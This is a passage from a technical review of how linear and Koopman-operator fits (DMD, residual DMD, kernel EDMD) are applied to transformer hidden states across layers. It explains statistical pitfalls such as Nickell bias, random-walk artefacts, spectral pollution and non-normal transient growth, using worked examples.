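Kim and colleagues report the ratio of fit error to update size, which converts to the same gain. The update is the identity baseline's error, so the square of the ratio is the share of that error left after fitting, and the gain is the rest. In LLaMA-2 7B, the ratios are 0.45 for the early layers, 0.58 for the middle layers and 0.72 for the late layers, which correspond to gains of roughly 80, 66 and 48 per cent.

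A fit can explain 99 per cent of the variance in the next state even when its error is 0.72 times as long as the layer's update. Suppose the update is 14 per cent as long as the next state. The error is then 0.72 × 0.14, or about 0.10, of the state's length, and about 0.01 of its squared length. The fit therefore explains about 99 per cent of the state's squared length but slightly less than half of the update's.

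The ratio of Kayal and Dashti's two mean errors is 0.78, close to Kim and colleagues' figure for late layers. The comparison is loose because the models and fits differ. Kim and colleagues centred inputs and successors separately, so their baseline moves every state by the layer's average update, which makes it harder to beat than one that copies the state unchanged. Kim and colleagues' ratio also depends on truncation, as discussed earlier.

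They warn that the ratio can be large just because the update is tiny, and use it mainly to flag unreliable fits. The extreme case is a network trained with Fixup or ReZero, which start each layer's update at or near zero. At the start of training, the fitted operator is almost the identity, and nearly all its eigenvalues lie near the unit circle. Under Kim and colleagues' risk score, this would indicate a high chance of failure, yet such networks often train stably. They conclude that the spectrum is uninformative until training has made the updates large enough to observe. The same caution applies to any trained layer with a very small update.

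### From "secretly linear" to the update itself

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) popularised the idea that transformers are almost linear. They compared the states at adjacent layers in language models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. To compute a linearity score, they centred both sets of states, scaled each set to total size 1, and subtracted the squared error of the best linear map from 1. The score, which amounts to variance explained on the fitted data, was about 0.99.

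In the same paper, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linearity fell significantly when they subtracted each layer's input and scored only the update. This is the main qualification to the high original score, which they attributed partly to the updates being small relative to the residual stream. The errors in some layers of OPT-1.3B also had a long tail, with most tokens following the linear map closely and a few departing strongly from it.

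In one experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with a penalty that pushed the states of adjacent layers to point in the same direction, and the layers' updates became less linear. They suggest that the models compensated for the smaller differences between layers with more nonlinear processing, but they did not test this explanation. High similarity between adjacent states therefore doesn't indicate whether a linear map can predict the update.

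In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) later fitted the update directly using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and divided the error by the squared size of the update. The variance explained is then exactly the gain over identity. The table compares these results with the gains implied by Kim and colleagues' ratios. For Kim and colleagues, the columns are averages over thirds of the network. For Salfati, they are the first, sixteenth and last layers of Mistral 7B, and a single approximate figure for all layers of GPT-2.

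| Model | Analysis | Early gain | Middle gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Kim and colleagues | 80% | 66% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | Salfati | 17% | 58% | 93% |
| GPT-2 small | Kim and colleagues | 73% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small | Salfati | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The trends with depth conflict, even though LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B have similar architectures. GPT-2 shows a decline in one analysis and none in the other. Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict. Whitening gives all directions similar weight, whereas an unwhitened total depends mostly on the largest ones. Salfati found that two of GPT-2's 768 directions hold 90 per cent of the residual stream's variance after the fourth layer, so a few directions could dominate an unwhitened total for GPT-2.

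Sample size affects the Mistral figures because Salfati fitted and scored the map on the same 8,192 tokens, in 4,096 dimensions. Without a penalty, the fit would explain about half of a random update, which is close to the reported values in the middle of the network. The ridge penalty reduces this overfitting, but a fixed penalty suppresses the fit most where the input states are small. If the early states are smaller than the late ones, part of the rise with depth could come from the penalty. The high value for the last layer has independent support, since replacing that layer with a linear map raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 1.71 on held-out data.

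Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted a linear map from each feed-forward network's input to its output, leaving out attention and the skip connection, and scored it on held-out tokens. In GPT-2 small, the variance explained was 0.95 in the second layer, 0.996 in the third and only 0.22 in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but its second layer scored 0.45 and its last 0.99. Linearity therefore depends on what a particular network has learned, and it can differ sharply between adjacent layers. The pattern across layers barely changed when Whipp replaced encyclopaedia text with a novel or a book of mathematical puzzles.

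The update can have a high overall score even when a linear fit explains little of most output coordinates. GPT-2's third feed-forward network has the highest overall score, 0.996, but the median score across its 768 output coordinates is only 0.16, because nearly all the explained variance lies along one output direction. In Pythia's first layer, by contrast, the overall score is 0.92 and the median is 0.89, so most of the output is close to linear.

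The early figure of 0.99 still describes the residual stream. There is no comparable figure for the updates, and the evidence doesn't yet support a general rule about which layers are more linear.

### A random walk that seems to contract

Skip connections also make it harder to interpret eigenvalues slightly below 1, which analysts often read as slow decay. A useful null model is a network whose layers add independent random updates. The skip connections carry every update unchanged to the output, so nothing contracts, but a common way of centring the data makes the network look contractive.

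Consider one component that follows x(t) = x(t−1) + e(t) for T transitions, where the steps e(t) are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For each prompt, the analyst subtracts the mean of its T inputs from the inputs and the mean of its T successors from the successors. All prompts then go into one least-squares fit. If m is a prompt's mean input, the fitted multiplier differs from 1 by

Σ (x(t−1) − m)·e(t) / Σ (x(t−1) − m)²,

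where both sums run over all steps and prompts.

The state x(t−1) is independent of the next step, but m is not, because m includes later states that already contain this step. A large upward step raises the later states and with them the mean, which leaves the state before the step further below the mean. The numerator is therefore negative on average. Its expected value for one prompt is −(T − 1)/2, and that of the denominator is (T² − 1)/6. With many prompts the difference approaches

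−3/(T + 1).

The estimated eigenvalue for the 36 transitions of Qwen2.5-3B is therefore 1 − 3/37, or 0.92. Over 36 layers, that eigenvalue would leave only 5 per cent of the component, but all of it actually survives. Subtracting a single mean over all 37 states gives almost the same eigenvalue.

The effect also occurs in many dimensions, where the fitted matrix approaches 0.92 times the identity even if the random steps are larger in some directions than in others. All 2,048 eigenvalues would gather around 0.92, which could look like a uniform contraction learned by the network. Because the bias depends on depth, this value rises from 0.77 for 12 transitions to 0.96 for 80, so deeper networks would appear to lose information more slowly per layer.

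Econometricians call this effect Nickell bias, and it arises in data that follow many people or firms over a few years. Adding prompts does not reduce it. Testing on held-out prompts does not reveal it, because centring a new prompt also uses that prompt's later layers. On new prompts, the biased map beats the centred identity baseline by 1.5/(T + 1), or about 4 per cent for 36 transitions.

Pooling removes the bias if the analyst does not centre the data within each prompt. Means taken across many prompts, either at each layer or over all pairs, contain almost no information about one prompt's later updates. The estimate then approaches the correct value of 1.

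A fit to one trajectory is biased downwards even without centring, and the Dickey–Fuller test, which checks whether a series could be a random walk, has to allow for this. For one coordinate that starts at zero, the average bias is about −1.8/T without centring and −5.4/T with it. At T = 36, the estimates average roughly 0.95 and 0.85. Averaging the eigenvalues from a thousand separate fits preserves this bias. Walks that stay close to their mean tend to give the most biased estimates, and they count as much as the others. Putting all the pairs into one fit weights each walk by how far it moves, which removes the bias if the data are uncentred and reduces it to −3/(T + 1) if each prompt is centred.

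These formulas for a single trajectory apply to one coordinate. In the full space, a single random walk gives the spectrum described earlier, with one eigenvalue near 1 and the rest around 0.90.

Scaling every state to length 1 produces another apparent contraction. In many dimensions, random steps are nearly perpendicular to the current state, so the state keeps getting longer. If the starting state and each step have length 1, the state's squared length grows from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on. After scaling, transition t shrinks the old content by a factor of √(t/(t + 1)), counting from t = 1. These factors average 0.95 over 36 transitions, and a pooled fit to many such walks returns that value for every eigenvalue. The null model can therefore produce eigenvalues just inside the unit circle, like those Jacobs and colleagues found after scaling states whose original lengths grew with depth.

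A closer null model uses the network's own data. It starts from each prompt's real first state and, at every layer, adds the update from a different, randomly chosen prompt. This preserves the size and average direction of the updates at each layer but breaks their dependence on the state. Running the same analysis on these artificial trajectories shows how much contraction the procedure creates by itself.

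### Smooth curves from random steps

Plots of hidden states can mislead in the same way. Analysts often project a trajectory onto its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most, and look for a simple path. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what a random walk looks like in such a plot. The paper studies how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies equally to states that move through layers.

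When there are many more dimensions than steps, a random walk's position along its k-th principal component follows a cosine that completes k half-cycles over the walk. Any two components together trace a smooth Lissajous curve, the figure produced by two oscillations at right angles, and the first two trace a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove this for any step distribution with mean zero, provided the steps spread over many more directions than there are steps. Their simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

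The variance is also concentrated in the first few components. The k-th component holds 6/(π²k²) of it, which is 61 per cent for the first and 15 per cent for the second. For a walk with 37 states, the first 10 components hold about 95 per cent. Independent random updates would therefore produce both a smooth arc through depth and a low apparent dimension, so neither is evidence that the layers follow a common rule.

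These curves can affect DMD as well as plots. In the limit of many dimensions, the first component of a 37-state walk is an exact cosine, and delay embedding would assign it an undamped rotation of 4.9 degrees per layer. The rotation comes from the choice of component, because the steps have no preferred direction or period.

### Fitting and scoring the update

Fitting B to the updates and scoring it by how much of the update it predicts corrects for the skip connection. Some analyses of Jacobians, the matrices of a layer's local derivatives, remove the identity for the same reason. In an untruncated least-squares fit with enough data, B equals A − I and has the same prediction errors as A. Only the denominator of the score changes, from the size of the state to the size of the update.

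With truncation or a ridge penalty, choosing to fit the state or the update also changes the fit itself. A truncated fit to the state loses the discarded directions, whereas a truncated fit to the update passes them through unchanged. A ridge penalty pulls the estimated map from one state to the next towards zero if the fit is to the state, and towards the identity if it is to the update. For a network with skip connections, the identity is usually the more sensible default.

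The analyst should compute the gain separately for every layer on held-out prompts, especially for a pooled operator, which may predict better than the baseline on average but worse at many layers. The analyst should also report the length of the update relative to the state, because a large gain on a tiny update may do little to improve the prediction of the next state.

Two baselines slightly stronger than a plain copy of the input help explain where a gain comes from. The first adds the layer's average update to the input. The second, the scaled copy, also multiplies the input by one fitted number. If a layer multiplies every state by 1.05, a matrix fitted to it has a gain of 100 per cent over the plain copy but none over the scaled copy. If most of a fitted matrix's gain disappears against the scaled copy, the matrix has captured little beyond overall growth or decay.

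The median gain over coordinates, after subtracting each coordinate's mean, shows whether the result depends on a few large directions. The analyst should also solve the least-squares problem directly instead of training a linear layer by gradient descent. Whipp found that 3,000 training steps explained only about 25% of the variance for GPT-2's second feed-forward network, while the exact solution explained 95%. This shortfall could be mistaken for nonlinearity, but it was caused by slow convergence on coordinates of very different sizes.

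## Testing whether an eigenvalue is real

A linear map can predict a layer's update well and still have eigenvalues that correspond to nothing in the system. The fitted matrix represents the Koopman operator K only on a finite dictionary, which can add false eigenvalues and miss real ones. Residual DMD checks each eigenvalue against the data, but researchers have used it mainly on fluids, and it only partly carries over to transformers.

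### How a finite dictionary creates eigenvalues

Arnold's cat map sends each point (x, y) in the unit square to (2x + y, x + y), then drops the whole-number part of each coordinate. The map is reversible and preserves area, so K never changes the average squared size of a function, and no function decays.

Write w(a, b) for the wave exp(2πi(ax + by)). One step turns w(a, b) into w(2a + b, a + b), so

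w(1, 0) → w(2, 1) → w(5, 3) → w(13, 8).

Suppose the dictionary contains a constant and the first three waves. Extended DMD reproduces the first two arrows exactly. The third leads to w(13, 8), which is uncorrelated with everything in the dictionary, so least squares replaces it with zero. The fitted matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0, 0 and 0. The three zeros arise because the components leave the dictionary, but they could be mistaken for a sign that the components vanish. Adding w(13, 8) to the dictionary only adds another zero eigenvalue, because its successor is also outside the dictionary.

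The true spectrum of K is the whole unit circle, but the matrix's eigenvalues include only one point of it. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (Herwig, Colbrook and colleagues, 2025) calls the false eigenvalues spectral pollution and the missing points spectral invisibility.

Whether an eigenvalue counts as false also depends on which functions K acts on. Colbrook stresses that the operator depends on the analyst's choice of function space as well as on the rule. Herwig and colleagues studied a map of the circle with known eigenvalues. The eigenfunctions lie outside the usual space of square-integrable functions, but the eigenvalues still influenced the fitted matrices. A claim that an eigenvalue is real should therefore specify the function space.

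### Closed dictionaries and several fixed points

The fit is exact only if the dictionary is closed under the dynamics, meaning that one step turns each function in it into a linear combination of those functions. The dictionary of x₁, x₂ and x₁² in the earlier example is closed, but many systems have no useful finite dictionary that is closed.

No finite dictionary of continuous functions that includes x itself can be closed under the rule F(x) = 2x/(1 + x). The rule has fixed points at 0 and 1, and any state between them tends to 1 forwards in time and to 0 backwards in time. If such a dictionary existed, its values would follow a linear rule, so each would be a sum of terms such as λⁿ, possibly multiplied by powers of n. A term grows without bound forwards in time if |λ| > 1, and backwards in time if |λ| < 1. If |λ| = 1, the term never settles unless it is constant. No such sum can tend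 to 0 in one direction and 1 in the other, as x must.

Brunton, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz made the general claim in *Koopman Invariant Subspaces and Finite Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems for Control* (2016) that a finite closed dictionary can include the state only if the system has a single isolated fixed point. Arathoon and Kvalheim later constructed exceptions in two or more dimensions, but the argument above still rules out such a dictionary for any system in which a trajectory connects two fixed points.

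Infinite sums can describe such a trajectory, but each covers only part of it. The quantity u = x/(1 − x) doubles at every step. For x below 1/2, x = u − u² + u³ − …, which has eigenvalues 2, 4, 8 and so on. This expansion does not converge above 1/2, but x = 1 − v + v² − … does, where v = 1/u halves at every step. Its eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The same trajectory therefore has a growing spectrum before it reaches x = 1/2 and a decaying one afterward.

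In *Koopman mode expansions between simple invariant solutions* (2019), Page and Kerswell found such crossover points in a simple amplitude equation and in simulations of fluid between two sliding plates. DMD recovered either expansion only if its data did not straddle a crossover. The rule above shows what happens when the data do straddle one. Starting at x = 1/17, it reaches 16/17 in eight steps. Fitting y = ax + b to the first four transitions gives a = 1.41, and fitting it to the last four gives 0.71. Fitting it to all eight gives 0.99, which an analyst would read as a component that hardly changes.

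Normalization is another obstacle to closure in transformers. In models such as Qwen and Llama, each layer rescales each token's state to a standard length before computing an update. Doubling every token's state therefore leaves the update almost unchanged, whereas a linear map would double the update. As a result, the coordinates of the residual stream can be nearly closed only while the lengths of the token states stay within a limited range.

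### Spectra that are not lists of eigenvalues

Some systems have a continuous spectrum, which fills a curve or region and can't be described by a list of eigenvalues. Suppose each state moves around a circle at its own constant speed, and the speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 60 degrees per step. The best single multiplier for the function exp(iθ), where θ is the state's angle, has an angle of 30 degrees and a modulus of 0.955. An analyst would report a rotation that loses 4.5 per cent of its size at every step, although nothing decays and the states are only drifting out of phase. A set of prompts could produce the same effect if a component rotated at a different rate for each prompt.

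*Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke, 2022) describes continuous spectra as typical of chaotic and turbulent flow. For systems that preserve volume in a suitable sense, it estimates the spectrum as a smooth density over angles. The method measures how strongly a function correlates with itself after one step, two steps and so on, then combines these correlations in a weighted Fourier sum. More delays give finer detail, but one pass through Qwen2.5-3B allows at most 36, and the layers do not share a rule, so the method has little usable data.

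Adding noise to a system can turn a continuous spectrum into discrete decay rates. Böger, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) added noise to the chaotic Lorenz system for this reason in *A Response Theory Probe for Learned Stochastic AI Simulators, Tested on Lorenz-63*. Without noise, the spectrum on the system's attractor lies on the unit circle, so there are no decay rates to estimate. A decay rate can therefore be a real property of the noisy system even if the noise-free system lacks it.

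### Residual DMD step by step

Colbrook and Townsend introduced residual DMD in 2021. It needs only one more matrix than extended DMD, built from the successor states:

1. Compute G and C as before. G averages the products ψ_j(x)·ψ_k(x), and C averages ψ_j(x)·ψ_k(y).
2. Compute the extra matrix L, whose entry L(j,k) is the average of ψ_j(y)·ψ_k(y).
3. Solve Ca = λGa. Each solution gives a candidate eigenvalue λ and a candidate eigenfunction g = a₁ψ₁ + … + a_Nψ_N.
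4. Compute the eigenpair residual of each candidate.
5. Discard every candidate whose residual exceeds a chosen cut-off ε.

The residual measures how far g is from being multiplied by λ in one step. Its square is

res² = average of |g(y) − λg(x)|² / average of |g(x)|².

In terms of the matrices, with a real-valued dictionary, this equals

res² = a*(L − λCᵀ − λ̄C + |λ|²G)a / (a*Ga),

where a* is the conjugate transpose of a and λ̄ is the complex conjugate of λ. On the data that produced the pair, Ca = λGa simplifies the formula to

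res² = average of |g(y)|² / average of |g(x)|² − |λ|².

The false zero eigenvalues of the cat map have a residual of 1, because the matrix predicts that the function disappears when it actually keeps its size. For the rotations at different speeds, the residual is √(1 − 0.955²), or about 0.30. A cut-off of 0.1 rejects the eigenvalues in both examples.

With a fixed dictionary, in the limit of many samples, every retained λ is guaranteed to belong to the spectrum of some operator that differs from K by at most ε. If K is normal, meaning roughly that its eigenfunctions are perpendicular, its spectrum has a point within ε of λ. If K is non-normal, the nearest point can be much further away. For example, the earlier matrix A₁, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, but changing its zero to 0.1 produces an eigenvalue of about 0.95.

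A large residual does not prove that λ is wrong. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the earlier rule (0.5x₁, 0.75x₂ + x₁²) are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the dictionary omits x₁². DMD still returns the correct eigenvalue 0.75, but pairs it with x₂ instead of x₂ + 2x₁². The residual is √3, about 1.73, because the function is wrong. The method can also miss parts of the spectrum for which the matrix has no eigenvalue. Colbrook and colleagues address this with a second algorithm that goes through a grid of points z and finds, for each, the function in the dictionary with the smallest residual.

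Their first test case is a periodic wake behind a cylinder. They used 500 snapshots to choose a dictionary, and 1,000 from about 40 shedding periods later to compute the matrices. The true eigenvalues are the powers of one number on the unit circle, approximately 0.9676 + 0.2525i. With 200 linear functions, some residuals were as low as 0.00000001, and DMD captured the eigenvalues well up to about the 35th power. The same fit also produced many spurious eigenvalues, which could be identified by their residuals. A dictionary of 400 nonlinear functions captured the higher powers much better. At the point −0.5, the smallest residual fell towards 0.5 as the dictionary grew, which is correct because that point is 0.5 away from the unit circle.

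Analysts need to compute this residual, not the error in the matrix equation Ca = λGa. That error is almost zero for any correctly computed eigenvector, even if its eigenvalue is spurious.

### When every residual is zero

The test fails completely when there are no more snapshot pairs than dictionary functions and the pairs' inputs are linearly independent. The fit then reproduces every successor exactly, so g(y) = λg(x) at every sample and all residuals are zero. Even the 36 eigenvalues of a single prompt made of random vectors would pass any cut-off. Colbrook and colleagues warn that residuals are also unreliable when the number of functions is close to the number of samples.

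Their remedy is to choose the dictionary with one set of data and compute the matrices with another. For a transformer, the two sets should contain different prompts. A stricter version computes the eigenpairs from the first set and uses the second only for the residuals. This version requires the full residual formula, because the simplified one holds only on the data that produced the eigenpairs. The second set needs many more samples than the dictionary has functions. Böger and colleagues had about 100,000 snapshots for 729 functions, while the cylinder example had only five snapshots per function for the linear dictionary and 2.5 for the nonlinear one.

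Colbrook proposed another residual in *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition in the regime of fewer Snapshots than Dictionary Size* (2024). It gives each sample a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and the weighted successors, and measures how far the successors' total is from λ times the inputs' total. For the prompt made of random vectors, with the coordinates as features, this residual is between about 0.3 and 0.5 for most of the 36 eigenvalues, so a cut-off of 0.1 would reject them.

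Herwig and colleagues linked this alternative to the transfer operator, which carries densities of states forward, whereas K carries functions of the state. They proved that, with enough samples, a slightly modified version can rule out false eigenpairs of the transfer operator. A low value still cannot confirm that an eigenpair is true, because a kernel gives less weight to finer features, and two totals can differ in those features while the residual remains small.

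### What a small residual means between layers

Skip connections make small residuals easy to obtain. Suppose a layer adds independent noise to every component, and the noise is 9 per cent as large as the component. All the eigenvalues are then close to 1 and all the residuals are about 0.09, so every pair passes a cut-off of 0.1. The result is correct, since each component nearly persists for one layer, but we learn nothing from it about what the layer computes.

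The residual of plain copying, which sets λ to 1 for the same function, gives a useful comparison. On the fitted data the two satisfy

res(1)² = res(λ)² + |1 − λ|².

If λ is 0.95 with a residual of 0.09, copying the component unchanged (λ = 1) gives a residual of 0.103, which is only slightly worse. Even for a normal operator, the residual guarantees only that some point of the spectrum lies within 0.09 of 0.95. That range includes 1 and values slightly above it, so the test doesn't show that the component decays.

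Small errors also accumulate over repeated steps. Herwig and colleagues note that the gap between the true value of g after n steps and the prediction λⁿg can grow in proportion to n times the residual. If neither applying K nor multiplying by λ makes a function larger, a residual of 0.1 guarantees only that the gap stays below 3.6 times the size of g after 36 layers. To guarantee a gap below 10 per cent of the size of g, the residual must be below 0.003.

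For a pooled operator, the residual is an average over layers, so it depends on how the layers are weighted. Suppose one early layer multiplies a component by 0.6 and one late layer leaves it unchanged, and the component is 4.3 times larger at the late layer. The pooled eigenvalue is 0.98 and its residual is 0.09, which passes. If the analyst first rescales the states so that both layers count equally, the eigenvalue is 0.80 and the residual is 0.20, which fails. The method allows any weights, but its guarantee holds only for the weights used. Reporting the residual for each layer, with λ and g held fixed, avoids this dependence on weights. In this example, the eigenvalue of 0.98 has a residual of 0.38 at the early layer and 0.02 at the late one.

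A small residual at one layer does not guarantee a small residual at the next, because the next layer applies a different map. For A₁, the second coordinate is an exact eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5, so its residual is zero. If the next layer is A₂, with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5), and its inputs spread equally in all directions, the same pair has a residual of 2. To show that a function persists through depth, an analyst has to follow it through all the layers, though the multiplier may differ between layers. If the residual stays small at every layer, the product of the multipliers describes the function's growth.

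### Unpredictable context looks like error

Because of attention, a layer behaves like a random system when an analyst records only one token. K then gives the expected value of a function one step later. *Beyond expectations* (Colbrook, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that in this case the usual formula estimates the squared residual of the expected evolution plus the variance around it.

Suppose y = 0.9x + r, where x has variance 1 and r comes from the context, is independent of x, and has mean 0 and variance 0.04. Given x, the expected value of y is exactly 0.9x, so 0.9 is a true eigenvalue. But the usual formula gives a residual of 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.1 would discard this eigenvalue.

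Separating the two quantities requires several successors of the same state. An experimenter can obtain them by putting the same token vector into different prompts and running the layer on each. If y and y′ are two successors of x, averaging the product of g(y) − λg(x) and the conjugate of g(y′) − λg(x) estimates the squared residual alone, because the two context effects are independent and cancel on average. However, some of these combinations of token and context would never occur in ordinary text, and including them can change the average map being measured.

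### Kim and colleagues' filter

Kim and colleagues apply the residual test to each layer and by default remove eigenvalues with residuals above 0.1. They correctly use left eigenvectors of the fitted matrix, which give the eigenfunctions. The residual compares values of one function, so it does not depend on the coordinates, and whitening does not change it in an untruncated fit.

The sample size affects how much the filter removes. Kim and colleagues suggest that about 2,048 samples give reliable estimates for networks with 256 to 768 dimensions. With that many independent samples, an untruncated fit in 768 dimensions would have errors about 1.6 times as large on new data as on the fitted data, by the error factors given earlier, so a residual of 0.1 would rise to about 0.16. Their LLaMA-2 7B analysis had at most 512 distinct token states, so the filter would pass every eigenvalue of an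 untruncated fit. The filter is useful there only if truncation has reduced the number of directions well below 512.

The ratio of fit error to update size indicates which eigenvalues are likely to pass the filter. In the late layers of LLaMA-2 7B, the error is 0.72 times the update, so a typical direction passes only if its update is less than about 14 per cent of its spread across samples. In the early layers, where the ratio is 0.45, the limit is about 22 per cent. The filter therefore favours directions that the layer changes little, and these tend to have eigenvalues near 1. This matters because the main statistic is the share of eigenvalues with modulus between 0.90 and 1.05, and its definition allows that share to be calculated from only the eigenvalues that pass the filter. Publishing the share before and after filtering, along with the number of eigenvalues removed, would show how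 much the filter affects the result.

The cut-off is also coarse for a band only 0.15 wide. Even if the operator is normal, an eigenvalue at the band's centre, 0.975, with a residual of 0.1 is consistent with values from 0.875 to 1.075, so the test cannot confirm that an individual eigenvalue belongs in the band. The share may still be useful for forecasting training failure.

Böger and colleagues use residuals more cautiously, as a diagnostic rather than a condition for keeping an eigenvalue. They also calculate the correlation between an eigenfunction estimated from a simulator and one estimated from the true system. An analyst of transformers could estimate an eigenfunction from each half of the prompts, then calculate the correlation between the two on a separate set of prompts.

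### The kernel comparison

Kayal and Dashti's kernel comparison was also a test of closure, because they took the kernel's poor results as evidence that the linear dictionary is enough. The table gives the average relative error for each of the five kernel widths they tried. The widths are multiples of the usual starting value, which is based on the median distance between states.

| Kernel width | Error without whitening | Error with whitening |
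|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.92 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 5.66 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 11.83 | 4.66 |

The linear operator's error was 0.190. Six of the ten kernel fits had errors above 1, which is the error from predicting a vector of zeros. Errors this large point to a problem with the fit, not to an absence of nonlinear structure.

The method solves for its eigenvalues with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. If it used the same penalty to predict the next states directly, the total squared error on the fitted data could not exceed that of predicting zero. Average errors of 5 or 11 must therefore have another cause. The step that converts kernel eigenfunctions back into hidden states may be unstable, or a few states with very small norms may have enormous relative errors. Kayal and Dashti don't give the size of the penalty or the details of the conversion step,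 so we can't tell from the paper which explanation is right.

Both ends of the range of widths cause numerical problems. At width 2, two states at the median distance have a similarity of 0.88, so most entries of the similarity matrix are nearly equal and inverting it magnifies small errors. At width 0.1, the similarity at the median distance is about 2 × 10⁻²², so most states resemble only their close neighbours. In the extreme case, each state resembles only itself, and the fitted matrix moves each stored state to the next one in its prompt and drops the last. All its eigenvalues are then zero, like the false ones in the cat map, and it has one eigenvector per prompt instead of 36, which gives too few modes to rebuild the states.

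A poor result with one family of kernels is also weak evidence about others. Bolager, Hamzi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dictionary Learning for Kernel EDMD* that researchers have so far chosen kernels by intuition and manual tuning, and propose learning the parameters from data. In the cylinder example, Colbrook and colleagues used a different kernel, the Laplacian, and set its width from the average size of the centred snapshots.

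A fairer comparison would keep the linear functions and add nonlinear ones. Least squares can always set the new functions' coefficients to zero, so without a penalty the larger dictionary cannot have a greater total squared error on the fitted data. If it does, the calculation contains a mistake or is numerically unstable. The analyst would choose the kernel width on one set of prompts and compare the two dictionaries' predictions of the update on another.

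The linear dictionary might not be closed even if adding functions does not improve the fit, because both the original and the enlarged dictionary could lack the useful functions. In the earlier one-dimensional example, y = x + 0.1(x² − 1), the linear fit explains 98 per cent of the variance, but its eigenpair has a residual of 0.14. Adding sin x and sin 2x to the linear dictionary would not change the fit, since both are uncorrelated with the missing x² term when x is symmetric about zero. Adding x² would make the one-step prediction exact, but the dictionary would still not be closed, because the next step turns x² into a polynomial of degree four.

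## Reading growth, decay and rotation from eigenvalues

Even accurate eigenvalues can be misleading about how a state changes over a few dozen layers, because they describe its behavior after the same matrix has acted many times. Before then, a state can grow even if every eigenvalue has a modulus below 1.

### Growth without a growing eigenvalue

A state can grow temporarily even when the eigenvalues suggest that it should shrink at every step. This is called transient growth. For example, the matrix H with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8) has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, which suggest that every state shrinks by at least 10 per cent per step. But H takes the state (0, 1) to (1, 0.8) and then to (1.7, 0.64). After six steps the state is 2.71 times as long as at the start, and it does not drop below its original length until step 22.

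The starting state, 10·(1, 0) + (−10, 1), is the sum of two long vectors that nearly cancel, and they cancel less as one fades. The same thing happens in the earlier three-state example, where the eigenvectors are also not perpendicular. The effect is stronger here because (1, 0) and (−10, 1) lie along lines only 5.7 degrees apart.

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Perpendicular vectors can't cancel, so a normal matrix never stretches a state by more than the modulus of its largest eigenvalue. Two numbers commonly measure how far a non-normal matrix is from normal.

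The eigenvector condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the unit-length eigenvectors. It is 1 for a normal matrix, about 20 for H and infinite for the earlier matrix A₁, which lacks a full set of eigenvectors. Over n steps, a state can grow by at most a factor of κ times the nth power of the largest eigenvalue modulus.

The Henrici departure compares the entries of a matrix with its eigenvalues:

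δ(A) = √(‖A‖² − Σ|λ|²) / ‖A‖,

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for a normal matrix and can't exceed 1. For H it is 0.64.

As with A₁, non-normality makes the eigenvalues of H sensitive to small errors. The ε-pseudospectrum of a matrix is the set of all numbers that become eigenvalues under some change to the matrix of size at most ε. Replacing the zero in H by 0.02 produces an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the pseudospectrum for ε = 0.02 includes 1, although the nearest original eigenvalue is 0.1 away. An error of 0.02 is ordinary in a fitted coefficient. If the input and the noise have equal variance, it is the standard error from 2,500 independent samples.

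Kim and colleagues record κ for every layer alongside the eigenvalues. They also bound the average factor by which one step multiplies the squared length of a randomly directed vector. For a normal operator with no eigenvalue modulus above 1.05, this factor is at most 1.10 and at least 0.81 times the share of eigenvalues with modulus near 1. For a non-normal operator, the upper bound is multiplied by κ² and the lower bound is divided by κ². With κ = 20, the bounds would be about 440 and 0.002 times the share, too far apart to rule out much.

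All these measures depend on the choice of coordinates, as the whitening example showed. Fluid dynamicists can define length in terms of kinetic energy, but the Euclidean length of a residual stream vector has no such physical meaning.

### The lesson from shear flows

The traditional way to predict whether a smooth flow will become turbulent is to linearise the equations around that flow and look for an eigenvalue that corresponds to growth. In *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues*, Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues (1993) point out that this works for a fluid heated from below and for a fluid around a rotating inner cylinder, two problems whose operators are normal.

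Reading growth and decay from eigenvalues fails for shear flows, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. The Reynolds number is the ratio of a flow's inertia to its viscosity, and it rises with speed. For flow between two stationary plates, the eigenvalues predict that instability begins at a Reynolds number of 5,772, but experimenters have seen turbulence at about 1,000. For fluid between two sliding plates, the eigenvalues predict stability at every speed, but turbulence appears from about 350.

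Researchers had usually blamed the linearisation, but Trefethen and colleagues blamed the second step, because the linear operators in these flows are strongly non-normal. Weak vortices aligned with the flow carry slow fluid into fast regions and fast fluid into slow ones, which creates streaks much stronger than the vortices. H has the same one-way coupling, since its second coordinate affects the first but not the reverse.

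By their formulas, a disturbance between stationary plates can grow by a factor of about 14 at a Reynolds number of 1,000 before viscosity damps it. The response to small but continuous forcing can be about 3,300 times as large as the forcing. At a Reynolds number of 5,000, where the eigenvalues still predict stability, about 90 per cent of random changes of size 0.001 to a reduced version of the operator produced an eigenvalue that implies growth.

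Linear growth can't sustain turbulence on its own, because every small disturbance eventually decays. Trefethen and colleagues conjecture that nonlinear effects return some of the amplified energy to the vortices. In their two-variable model, doubling the Reynolds number only doubles the linear growth but cuts the size of the disturbance needed for sustained growth to about an eighth.

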